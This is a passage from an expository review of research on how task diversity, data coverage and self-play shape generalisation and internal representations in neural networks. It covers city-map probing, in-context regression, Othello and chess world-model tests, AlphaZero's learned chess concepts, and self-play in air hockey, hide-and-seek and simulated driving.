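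Learning the new cities through angles improved the network's answers about them on every task, but learning them through distances improved only its answers about distances. A full table of distances determines the layout of the cities, apart from rotation and reflection, so missing information does not explain why learning through distances didn't help with the other tasks.

Park expected a network trained on two tasks to do about as well as one trained on the better of the two alone. For example, if angle examples improve answers about perimeters by 60% of the possible amount and compass examples by 20%, training on both should give about 60%. Park tried all 21 pairs, and the pairs that did clearly worse than expected all included distance. So distance examples interfered with what the network would have learned from the other task.

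The same problem appeared in the internal representations. Park trained a linear probe to read the coordinates of 4,000 ordinary cities from these representations, then applied it to Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the new examples had included distance as when they had not. A network that had seen Atlantis from the beginning encoded its cities as accurately as any others, so Atlantis was not inherently difficult to represent. That network passed a version of the mango test, since the probe had not been trained on any cities from Atlantis.

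Distance was also the task whose single-task network least resembled the others. The similarity between two single-task networks partly predicted how well the seven-task network could transfer what it learned about new cities from one task to the other. Park hypothesizes that further training on distance stores new cities in directions of activity that the other tasks don't use. Kumar and colleagues' fractured representations are another possible explanation. Park describes the results as correlational, and they come from small networks in which only one task caused the harm.

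Park's seven-task network had a clean map of the cities it had been trained on, but this didn't guarantee that it would place new cities on the same map. Adding tasks made the representations more alike during the original training, but whether the map remained useful afterwards depended on the choice of task.

### When does a model stop memorising tasks?

Park's tasks were of seven kinds. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a single kind in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, so that they could vary the number of tasks over a much wider range. Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example had eight random inputs, x, and an answer, y = w · x plus noise. A transformer saw up to 16 examples of a task in a row and had to predict each answer from its inputs and the earlier examples. This is in-context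 learning, in which a model works out a task from its input without any change to its weights.

The researchers drew M tasks at random and used only those for training. A network could then follow one of two strategies. The first is to memorise the M lists. A perfect memoriser compares each stored list wᵢ with the examples and averages the lists, giving most weight to those that fit best:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

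Here Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that wᵢ makes on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The second strategy is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs, y is the list of answers and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the training tasks are one-dimensional and have only two slopes, 1 and 3, and a new task has a slope of 5. After an example with x = 1 and y = 5, the memoriser estimates a slope of 3, the closest in its training tasks, and more examples will never improve that estimate. Ridge regression estimates 5/1.25 = 4 after one such example and 20/4.25, or about 4.7, after four.

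With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memoriser. They did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 tasks they matched it on new tasks. Each network trained on about 128 million sequences in total, so each task appeared about 3,900 times when there were 32,768 tasks and 2 million times when there were 64.

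Raventós and colleagues gave the networks more data without adding tasks, and the effect depended on the number of tasks. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data made the networks more like the memoriser and worse at new tasks. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it made them more like ridge regression and better at new tasks.

The memoriser has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, however many there are, so the number of tasks can't fully explain why a network above the threshold learns a general method that scores worse in training. Raventós and colleagues suspect that some form of implicit regularisation, a bias in the network or its training algorithm, makes the general method easier to learn. Adding explicit regularisation, in the form of a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but hurt performance. A smaller network had a threshold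 of only about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks, probably because it had less capacity to memorise.

When the researchers trained the smaller network four times as long, the threshold didn't change. This suggests that the networks weren't using the general method only because they hadn't had time to memorise the tasks. They also weren't just relying on a blurred memory of the training tasks, because a memoriser that spread each stored list into a cloud of similar lists, by the amount that worked best on new tasks, still did worse than the transformer.

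That comparison helps with a problem in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, where models trained on many environments might have succeeded because some of those environments closely resembled the test. In regression, the researchers could calculate how well a model would do by relying on resemblance alone, and the transformers did better. The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A network evidently doesn't have to see tasks close to every new one.

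However, all the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn another kind of task this way. Raventós and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how to count the tasks in ordinary text. They mainly examined the networks' answers, so the result is evidence for a general method but only indirect evidence for an abstract representation.

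### Othello without a board

Even when a sequence model has only one task, such as predicting the next move in a game, its training data can cover more or fewer situations. An influential example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The colour of a square can change several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly reveal the current position.

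Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of Othello moves, without giving them the board or the rules. They trained one network on championship games and another on games of random legal moves. The networks usually predicted legal moves, and probes could recover much of the board from the networks' activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work better when they label discs as "mine" or "theirs" than when they label them black or white. The network seemed to encode the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

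Many readers took this as evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model. But *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, argued that the network's knowledge was a collection of separate rules of thumb. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a probe can read the board from many separate rules as well as from a unified code.

### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

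In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that depend only on a model's predictions. They treat a world as a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. A model has recovered the world if, after any legal sequence of moves, it allows exactly the legal continuations. A model that always allowed exactly the right next moves would meet this definition, but one that nearly always suggests a legal move may be very far from meeting it.

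Their example is a game called cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column, so the state of the game is the number of discs in each column. Suppose a model gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every move, regardless of the position. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of states have no full column, so the model's next move is almost always legal. With six rows, as in the ordinary game, only about 34% of states have no full column.

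Telling two positions apart may require checking several moves ahead. Suppose the third column has room for two more discs in one position and ten in another. One drop into that column is legal in both positions, but three consecutive drops are legal only in the second. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole sequences of later moves in two ways.

The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. A model with a correct world model should allow the same continuations after both, because the valid continuations depend only on the state. The researchers generate 30 continuations after one sequence and check whether the model gives every move in them a probability above 1% when they follow the other sequence. The score is the share of pairs for which every move passes.

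In the distinction test, the two sequences lead to different states, so some continuations, such as the three drops in the example, are valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows after one sequence and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the continuations the model treats this way that really do distinguish the two states. The model that always gives 1/7 would pass every compression test, because it treats all positions alike, but its recall on the distinction test is 0.

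Compression is the behaviour that most closely corresponds to an abstract representation of the state. A model that passes the compression test treats a position the same way whichever moves led to it. But the test measures only the model's outputs, so it can't show whether the consistent answers came from one internal code or many separate rules.

### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to Li's Othello networks and to new transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. They created three sets of routes from real taxi journeys and a map with 4,580 intersections. One contained the shortest route for each journey, another contained shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks. They also replaced some of a model's moves with other legal ones, which they call detours. The last column gives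 the share of games or routes that remained legal when 10% of moves were random detours.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
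| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

All three taxi models predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But it could barely navigate after a few detours, because it had no consistent map for planning another route.

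The random walks produced a better model than the shortest routes, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because there were about 31 times as many random walks and the model trained on them was about 17 times as large. The model trained on routes with traffic scored about as badly on the tests as the shortest-route model, although it had over ten times as many routes and was as large as the random-walk model. It still had only a third as many routes as the random-walk model, so quantity may explain some of the difference, but coverage probably explains more. The two Othello networks also differed in quantity, since Li and colleagues had more than a hundred times as many random games as championship games.

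Even the model trained on random walks did not learn a fully consistent map. It failed the compression test for half the states, although it passed every time when the test looked only one turn ahead. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, and it had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Adding random copying errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, distorted the map much less. Good coverage seems to have taught the model to tell places apart before it learned that different routes can lead to the same place.

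### Why expert play hides the rules

Experts rarely make moves that are legal but unwise. Chess masters give away a queen almost as rarely as they break the rules, though it is legal. A model trained to predict their moves therefore gives both kinds of move a low probability, and its training does little to teach it the difference. Similarly, if taxi drivers always take the shortest route, their trips never reveal the streets that lead away from the destination. Random players eventually try every legal move, so their games reveal the whole set of rules.

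This also makes Vafa and colleagues' tests harder to interpret. If a model gives a legal but foolish move a probability below 1%, the tests count the move as rejected, though the model may have predicted correctly that an expert would not play it. The right prediction for the same board can also depend on the opening, because an odd opening suggests a weaker player. Some of the championship network's failures may therefore reflect good imitation of people. The detours are more conclusive, because a model fails there only if the move it ranks as most likely is illegal. With detours on 10% of moves, the championship network completed only 5% of games legally, so it had real gaps in its knowledge of the rules.

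### Chess models under attack

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used chess for a harder version of the comparison. They trained 24 transformers on six collections of games with four training objectives. Three collections contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three were curated and contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish against other programs, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

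They call a model sound if its top choice is legal after every legal sequence of moves. To look for counterexamples, they have an attacker play white from an opening in the training data. The attacker makes only legal moves and wins if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. None of the 24 models was sound, although those trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games.

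The table gives the attacker's success rate under three conditions. In the first two, the model had learned to predict the next move, and the attacker played either random moves or the legal moves to which the model gave the highest probability. In the third, the attacker played random moves, but the model had learned to spread its probability over all legal moves.

| Training games | Next-move training, random attacker | Next-move training, model's own choices | All-legal-moves training, random attacker |
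|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 41.9% | 97.5% |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 40.8% | 93.1% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 17.2% | 87.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3% | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 14.9% | 19.0% | 91.3% |
| 16 million Lichess | 10.7% | 28.7% | 91.4% |

More data usually made the models more reliable. The clearest evidence comes from the random collections, because they differ only in size. Training on twenty times as many games reduced failures against the random attacker from 95.4% to 67.3%. But the strongest attack, which looks for the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply, still succeeded 97.2% of the time against the model trained on 10 million random games. The extra data mainly delayed the failure, since the average game lasted about 52 moves after the opening instead of 21.

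The training objective has a more confusing effect. Training on all legal moves raised failures against the random attacker in every collection, even though it should teach the rules directly. In the Lichess model, failures rose from 10.7% to 91.4%, but the average game also lengthened from 50 moves to 132. Many models trained this way on large collections played reliably until a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in training, and then suddenly failed. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models don't use an abstract representation of the board that is independent of the game's length. Part of the problem may be that networks of this design learn a separate code for each place in the sequence, and training never reached the later places.

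How sound a model looks depends as much on the attack used to test it as on its training data. Choosing the moves the model rates least likely, as in Vafa and colleagues' detours, was about as effective as choosing moves at random. The attack that looks ahead for illegal replies was much more effective, so a model that withstands a weak attack can still fail under a stronger one.

### Did expert data teach the rules better?

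The chess results appear to contradict the finding that random games are better for learning rules. With next-move training, the random attacker beat the Lichess model in 10.7% of games and the model trained on 10 million random games in 67.3%. The strongest attack succeeded about 39% of the time against the Lichess model and 97.2% of the time against the random-games model. Only the attacker that followed the model's own choices succeeded more often against the Lichess model (28.7%) than against the random-games model (17.2%). In most of those failures, the Lichess model wrongly declared that the game was over, and about 70% of its training games had ended early, usually because a player resigned.

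One reason for the advantage is that the Lichess model played shorter games. Its games against the random attacker averaged 50 moves, compared with about 107 for the model trained on random games, presumably because a model that imitates competent players often checkmates an opponent that moves at random. The Lichess model failed about once every 470 moves, and the other model about once every 160. This rough adjustment for game length reduces the gap from about sixfold to threefold.

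Balogh and Jelasity suggest that curated data make a model concentrate its probability on a few good moves and steer the game into familiar positions. They tested this by starting games with random openings that were not in the training data. After 10, 20 and 30 random moves by each player, the strongest attack succeeded against the Lichess model 66.7%, 78.5% and 86.4% of the time. The model's apparent soundness therefore depended heavily on familiar positions.

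Even so, 86.4% is below the 97.2% for the model trained on random games, which had the advantage of openings from its own training data. The Lichess collection was larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expert play. But these results don't support a simple claim that random data make models break fewer rules.

The two studies measure different things. A sound model needs to find only one legal move in each position, and a sensible move is always legal. Vafa and colleagues' tests also require a model to know which other moves are legal. Balogh and Jelasity ran a similar test, comparing the moves their models gave a probability of at least 1% with the full set of legal moves. The models trained on random games matched the legal moves more closely, though training on all legal moves reduced the disadvantage of curated data. Wide coverage seems to teach a more complete set of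 rules, while expert data can teach a model to choose legal moves reliably in the positions experts tend to reach.

### Does the model use the board it encodes?

Li et al. and Nanda et al. argued that the board state that probes find in Othello networks helps cause the networks' move predictions. Balogh and Jelasity doubt that this holds in most of their chess models. They trained half of the models jointly with a linear probe, so that these networks had to encode the board as well as predict moves. The probes became extremely accurate, at almost 100% on the large collections of games, but the models were hardly more reliable. In models trained on 10 million random games, for instance, the strongest attack succeeded 97.6% of the time with the probe and 97.2% without it.

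Another of their attacks chose white's moves to make the board state decoded by the probe as inaccurate as possible. It increased the probe's errors, but was often less effective than random moves at causing the model to play illegally. When the Lichess model did make an illegal move under this attack, the move was legal on the probe's decoded board only 19.3% of the time. In most cases, then, a probe could read enough information from the model to rule out the move, but the model made it anyway.

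The researchers also compared the change in the final layer's activity that would improve the probe's prediction with the change that would improve the model's. The two directions were almost at right angles. Their average cosines were no larger than about 0.04 in magnitude, which is typical of two unrelated directions in a layer of 768 units.

The chess results give good reason to doubt that an accurate probe on the last layer reveals how a model plays. But the experiments examined only that layer, where a network may already have converted its representation of the board into a choice of move. Earlier layers could still use that representation to make the choice, as the middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting network did with the count.

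## How does self-play produce abstractions from a small set of rules?

The sequence models in the chess and Othello studies learned from games that researchers had collected or generated. In self-play, an agent produces its own games, so its training data change as it improves. AlphaZero is the best-known example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this one algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go starting from random play, with a separate network for each game.

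### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position, s, and returns p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, an estimate of the game's result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network's weights are random at first, so neither output is useful yet.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates 800 continuations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that have a high probability in p, that have led to positions with a high v, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. The search then returns π, a second list of move probabilities, based on how often the simulations began with each move.

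AlphaZero draws a move from π, plays it, and does the same for the other side until the game ends. The rules determine the result, z, which is 1, 0 or −1. Positions from the game then become training examples, with π and z as the right answers. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the result. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. Suppose the search gives the only two legal moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the network gives each move 0.5, the term is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum of about 0.33 when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third term regularises the network by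 penalising large weights, and the constant c sets its strength.

The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. This works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training the network to imitate the search improves that guess, which gives the next search a better starting point. Training also uses the results of finished games, so the network learns from what wins.

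### What AlphaZero started with

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the exact rules, which its search used to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. In effect, AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and an unambiguous measure of success. DeepMind also arranged the network's inputs and outputs as grids that match the board, capped the length of games, and used the typical number of legal moves to decide how much randomness to add. It did not supply human games, an opening book, a table of solved endgames or piece values.

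AlphaZero's network never had to learn which moves are legal, because the program set the probability of illegal moves to zero. It also received the position directly, whereas the sequence models had to infer it from a list of moves. AlphaZero can therefore show whether a learner that already has the rules forms general concepts about how to play well, but it isn't evidence that a learner can discover a world's rules from limited data.

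AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. But AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second as it played, so we can't tell from the results alone what the network had learned.

### Chess concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as any quantity that a program can calculate from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. Many of the concepts came from the formula that Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions, and the researchers wrote 116 others.

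The researchers trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies of the network along the way. For each concept, they fitted a separate probe to each of the network's 20 main layers in each copy. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. A penalty pushed most of a probe's weights to zero, so the probe could use only a small share of the layer's 16,384 units. For comparison, the researchers also fitted probes that took the raw board as input and probes that predicted random numbers instead of concepts.

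The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's hidden layers than from the raw board. One of the most complex was Stockfish's overall score for a position. Probes could barely predict this score early in training, and their accuracy began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe on the tenth layer or later explained more than 75% of the variance in the score. For many other concepts, accuracy began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

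The concepts also appeared at different depths. Information about checks and possible captures of the queen built up over the first few layers, while information about whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move increased throughout the network. This suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before the search begins. For some concepts, such as the balance of threats between the two sides, probe accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. A probe on the last layer alone, like those in Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments, would miss much of this information.

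McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula omits such captures because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's network had apparently taken them into account.

The researchers tried to predict v from the concepts' values to see which concepts mattered for the network's estimate of the result. Early in training, the number and type of pieces on each side predicted v best. King safety and piece mobility became important only later. This resembles how people learn chess, although AlphaZero's openings developed in a quite different order from their history in human play.

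The study has the usual weaknesses of probing, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained and tested the probes on the same kind of position, so they did not check whether the probes work on unfamiliar kinds. But the network itself had trained only on its own games, and its activity still carried information about these concepts in unfamiliar positions from games between people.

### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

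A list of human concepts can't reveal anything that people don't already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, therefore looked for concepts without naming them first. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose in a position with worse lines that it had considered. If a concept explains the choice, the network's activity should contain more of it along the chosen line. So they searched for a direction, v, in the activity of one layer that satisfies

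v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity on the chosen line and z⁻ the activity on a worse one. (This v is unrelated to the estimate of the result.) Some concepts concern what a player avoids, and for those the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that met the condition, the method preferred those with few non-zero weights.

Many of these directions were useless because they described only a single position or something already familiar. The researchers filtered them with a teaching test, in which the full AlphaZero taught an earlier version of the network on positions that strongly displayed a concept. They then checked how often this student chose AlphaZero's move in other positions that displayed it. The test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest by checking whether a concept was easier to build from the network's activity in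 AlphaZero's games than from its activity in human games.

The teaching test is fairly good evidence of abstraction, because what the student learned in some positions carried over to others. In the examples that Schut and colleagues present, students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the concept's test positions. But fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters, so the experiment shows that AlphaZero had some general concepts, not that most of its knowledge was general.

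Schut and colleagues also tested whether the network uses such directions. They fitted directions for known strategic themes and pushed the network's activity along each one while it tried to solve puzzles on the matching theme. This could improve its choice of moves, and it helped most for the directions that had fitted best.

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the new concepts to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. These percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean that together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the calculations and 24 of 52 afterwards.

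One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, which weakened the squares around the king and made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. A grandmaster who studied another concept found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a different puzzle afterwards.

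The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment had no control group, so the grandmasters may have learned something about AlphaZero's general style, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The comparison between student networks is therefore stronger evidence that the concepts are general, while the human experiment suggests that people can learn at least some of them.

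### How little of chess did it see?

A rough calculation shows how small a part of chess AlphaZero encountered. Silver and colleagues report 44 million training games. They don't give the average length, but in McGrath and colleagues' training run no game could last longer than 512 plies, or single moves by one player. If we assume that every game was that long, AlphaZero met at most

44,000,000 × 512 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁰ positions

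*Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) cites an estimate of about 10⁴⁵ legal chess positions. By that estimate, AlphaZero's games contained a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of these. The true fraction is smaller, because most games are much shorter than this assumes and many positions recur. Including positions that AlphaZero considered but never played raises the fraction to only about 2 × 10⁻³², even if each of the 800 simulations per move reached a new position.

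The number of legal chess positions is very uncertain. *Sequencing Chess* (2016) estimates it at 10⁴², give or take seven powers of ten, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 10⁴⁷ for the size of the game's state space. Even at the low end of the first estimate, 10³⁵, AlphaZero's games would have contained only a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ of the legal positions.

AlphaZero can't have succeeded by memorising positions, since its games would soon leave the ones it had stored. But this doesn't prove that it learned abstractions, because an image network also sees only a tiny fraction of all possible images and can still rely on shortcuts. Measuring AlphaZero's coverage against all legal positions is also somewhat misleading, because most of them are arrangements of pieces that no sensible game would produce. It must have covered a far larger share of the positions that matter in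 strong play, though there is no good estimate of how much larger.

### Where the variety comes from

If two copies of a network always chose their best move, they could play the same game over and over. AlphaZero avoids this partly through randomness. In McGrath and colleagues' version, the program picked the first 30 plies of each game at random, weighted by the search results, and added noise to the network's move probabilities. It still trained on an average of at most 30 positions per game, because neighbouring positions are too alike.

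The rest of the variety comes from the opponent. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on self-play for driving, calls this effect an automatic curriculum, in which an agent's opponents improve at the same rate as the agent. A beginner plays against other beginners, so it can sometimes win and learn from the difference between its wins and losses. As it and its opponents improve, its old tactics stop working and it faces positions that weaker play would never have reached.

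In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained without self-play, only against a fixed opponent, learned to beat that opponent by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent trained by self-play. Both agents had the same table, puck and rules, and the first had plenty of practice, but it had learned a shortcut that worked against one opponent instead of learning to play air hockey well.

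### Alice and Bob

Self-play doesn't need a competitive game. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split one agent into two parts, which they call Alice and Bob. Alice acts in the world for a while and then stops. Bob then has to undo what Alice did or, if the world can be reset, repeat it. Their rewards are

R_B = −γt_B
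R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and γ is a scaling constant. Bob does best by finishing quickly. Alice does best when Bob takes much longer than Alice did.

Suppose γ is 1 and Alice and Bob have 30 steps in total. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob needs 12, Alice's reward is 7. If Bob also needs 5, it is 0. If Bob fails, all the remaining steps count as his, so Alice gets 25 − 5 = 20. If Alice had taken 10 steps on a task that Bob failed, the reward would be 20 − 10 = 10. Alice therefore gets the largest reward from the shortest task that Bob can't yet do. Once Bob can do it as quickly as Alice, the reward drops to 0, and Alice has to find another task.

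Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that this process can settle only when Bob takes the fastest route between any two states. If Bob were slow on some task, Alice could earn a reward by setting that task, and Bob could then gain by getting faster. The argument assumes a finite world in which actions have predictable effects and episodes begin in every possible state.

It also treats Bob's behaviour as a table with a separate entry for every pair of states, so Bob could master every task Alice might set without forming any abstraction.

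The first experiment used a corridor with 25 positions. When Alice moved at random, Bob learned quickly at first, but his performance later suffered because Alice never set long journeys. When Alice learned as well, the tasks became steadily harder, and Bob eventually did as well as an agent given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. In a maze with a light switch and a locked door, practice with Alice helped Bob learn to reach a flag much sooner than an agent that trained only on reaching the flag.

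### Hide-and-seek

Competition between teams can produce longer chains of new problems. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The researchers identified six phases of strategy, each of which forced the other team to adapt. For example, hiders learned to build shelters out of several boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over them.

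The goal of the game stayed the same throughout. Shelters aren't part of the rules, but once one team can build them reliably, the other has to learn to get past them. A single goal can therefore lead to a series of tasks that no designer specified. Baker and colleagues also compared competition with intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring rather than for completing an outside task. They found that competition produced behaviour much closer to skills that people would recognise as useful.

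The six phases describe behaviour, however, so they don't show whether the agents had a general code for ramps or boxes.

### Learning to drive without human drivers

The largest of these experiments concerns driving, which has less tidy rules than a board game. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a single network to control every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator they built, called Gigaflow. Training used no data from human drivers. A full run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

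The world contained only eight maps with 136 km of road between them. The agents drove far enough to cover every stretch about 12 million times, so most of the variety must have come from elsewhere. The simulator stretched, skewed and flipped the maps at random, and placed up to 150 agents at random points with random destinations. The agents also differed in size, turning circle and reward weights, so one might lose a lot of reward for running a red light and another very little. Each agent knew its own settings but not the others', so it had to cope with traffic that ranged from cautious drivers to a few that would drive against the flow.

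As training went on, most of the experience became routine, such as driving straight along a clear road. To concentrate training on unusual situations, the team discarded up to 80% of the samples, keeping only those in which an action turned out much better or much worse than the critic predicted. Some skills still took a long time to develop. In one test, several lanes of traffic had to merge into one to get past an obstacle, and the agents did this reliably only after roughly 90 million km of training.

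The team then tested the network, without further training, on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best previous system on each, although those systems had been trained or designed for that benchmark. The training maps seem to have been variants of CARLA's own, so the other two benchmarks, which use maps of real places and recorded traffic, are better tests of generalisation. In nuPlan, the network had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged none of them to be its fault. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged five to be both its fault and avoidable.

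The paper also reports that the network drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, but this test was run in Gigaflow itself, with less noise than in training, and the same network controlled all the other traffic in a safety-first setting. The benchmark results are more informative because the other road users behaved in ways the network had not encountered.

Later work suggests that the choice of roads matters too. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained by self-play alone scored 0.312 with 10 training maps, 0.868 with 1,000 and 0.908 with 50,000. A map count is a crude measure of variety, since Gigaflow altered its eight maps at random and some had as much as 40 km of lanes. Still, the result shows that traffic made up of copies of the agent can't fully replace a variety of places. *What Emerges and What Breaks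 in Self-Play Driving* (2026) worked towards reproducing Gigaflow's results with different software and a modified training process, but its agents did not perform as well.

None of this establishes that the driving network formed abstract representations, because the researchers didn't probe for them. Its behaviour provides some indirect evidence. For example, when they changed only the vehicle's size, a slim one squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn and a larger one made a three-point turn. We would expect this if the network related the vehicle's dimensions to the space available.

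### Short descriptions and varied experience

The length of a world's description is a poor guide to how varied an agent's experience in it can be. The rules of chess fit on a few pages but allow about 10⁴⁵ positions. Gigaflow's world consists of eight maps, simple physics and a random number generator, but it produced traffic jams, blocked junctions and contested merges that no one had scripted. An agent also doesn't need to encounter most of a world's states if it can generate the informative ones, where a better general rule would lead to a better result.

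If this is right, AlphaZero formed its abstractions from varied experience. It played tens of millions of different games against opponents that kept improving. In self-play, the learner generates this variety itself. The designer has to provide an environment that allows enough variety, but doesn't have to collect the situations or decide in advance which ones matter.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the description is accurate. Chess programs can follow the rules exactly, but a traffic simulator only approximates real roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and largely left out the problem of perception. *Pictura* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's agents received exact information about their surroundings, which few if any sensors on a real car could provide.

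Experience also has to be quick and safe to generate, and easy to score. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that self-play needs billions of steps to match or exceed human performance, and Gigaflow used more than a trillion. This rules out worlds where each attempt takes a day or mistakes do permanent damage. Alice and Bob need a world that they can reverse or reset, and AlphaZero needs the result of each game.

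Another premise is that the agent itself generates the informative part of its training experience. Random tasks were not enough for Bob, and AlphaZero needed added noise to keep its games varied. Copies of the same agent can also share a weakness that none of them exploits, as later attacks on Go programs showed.

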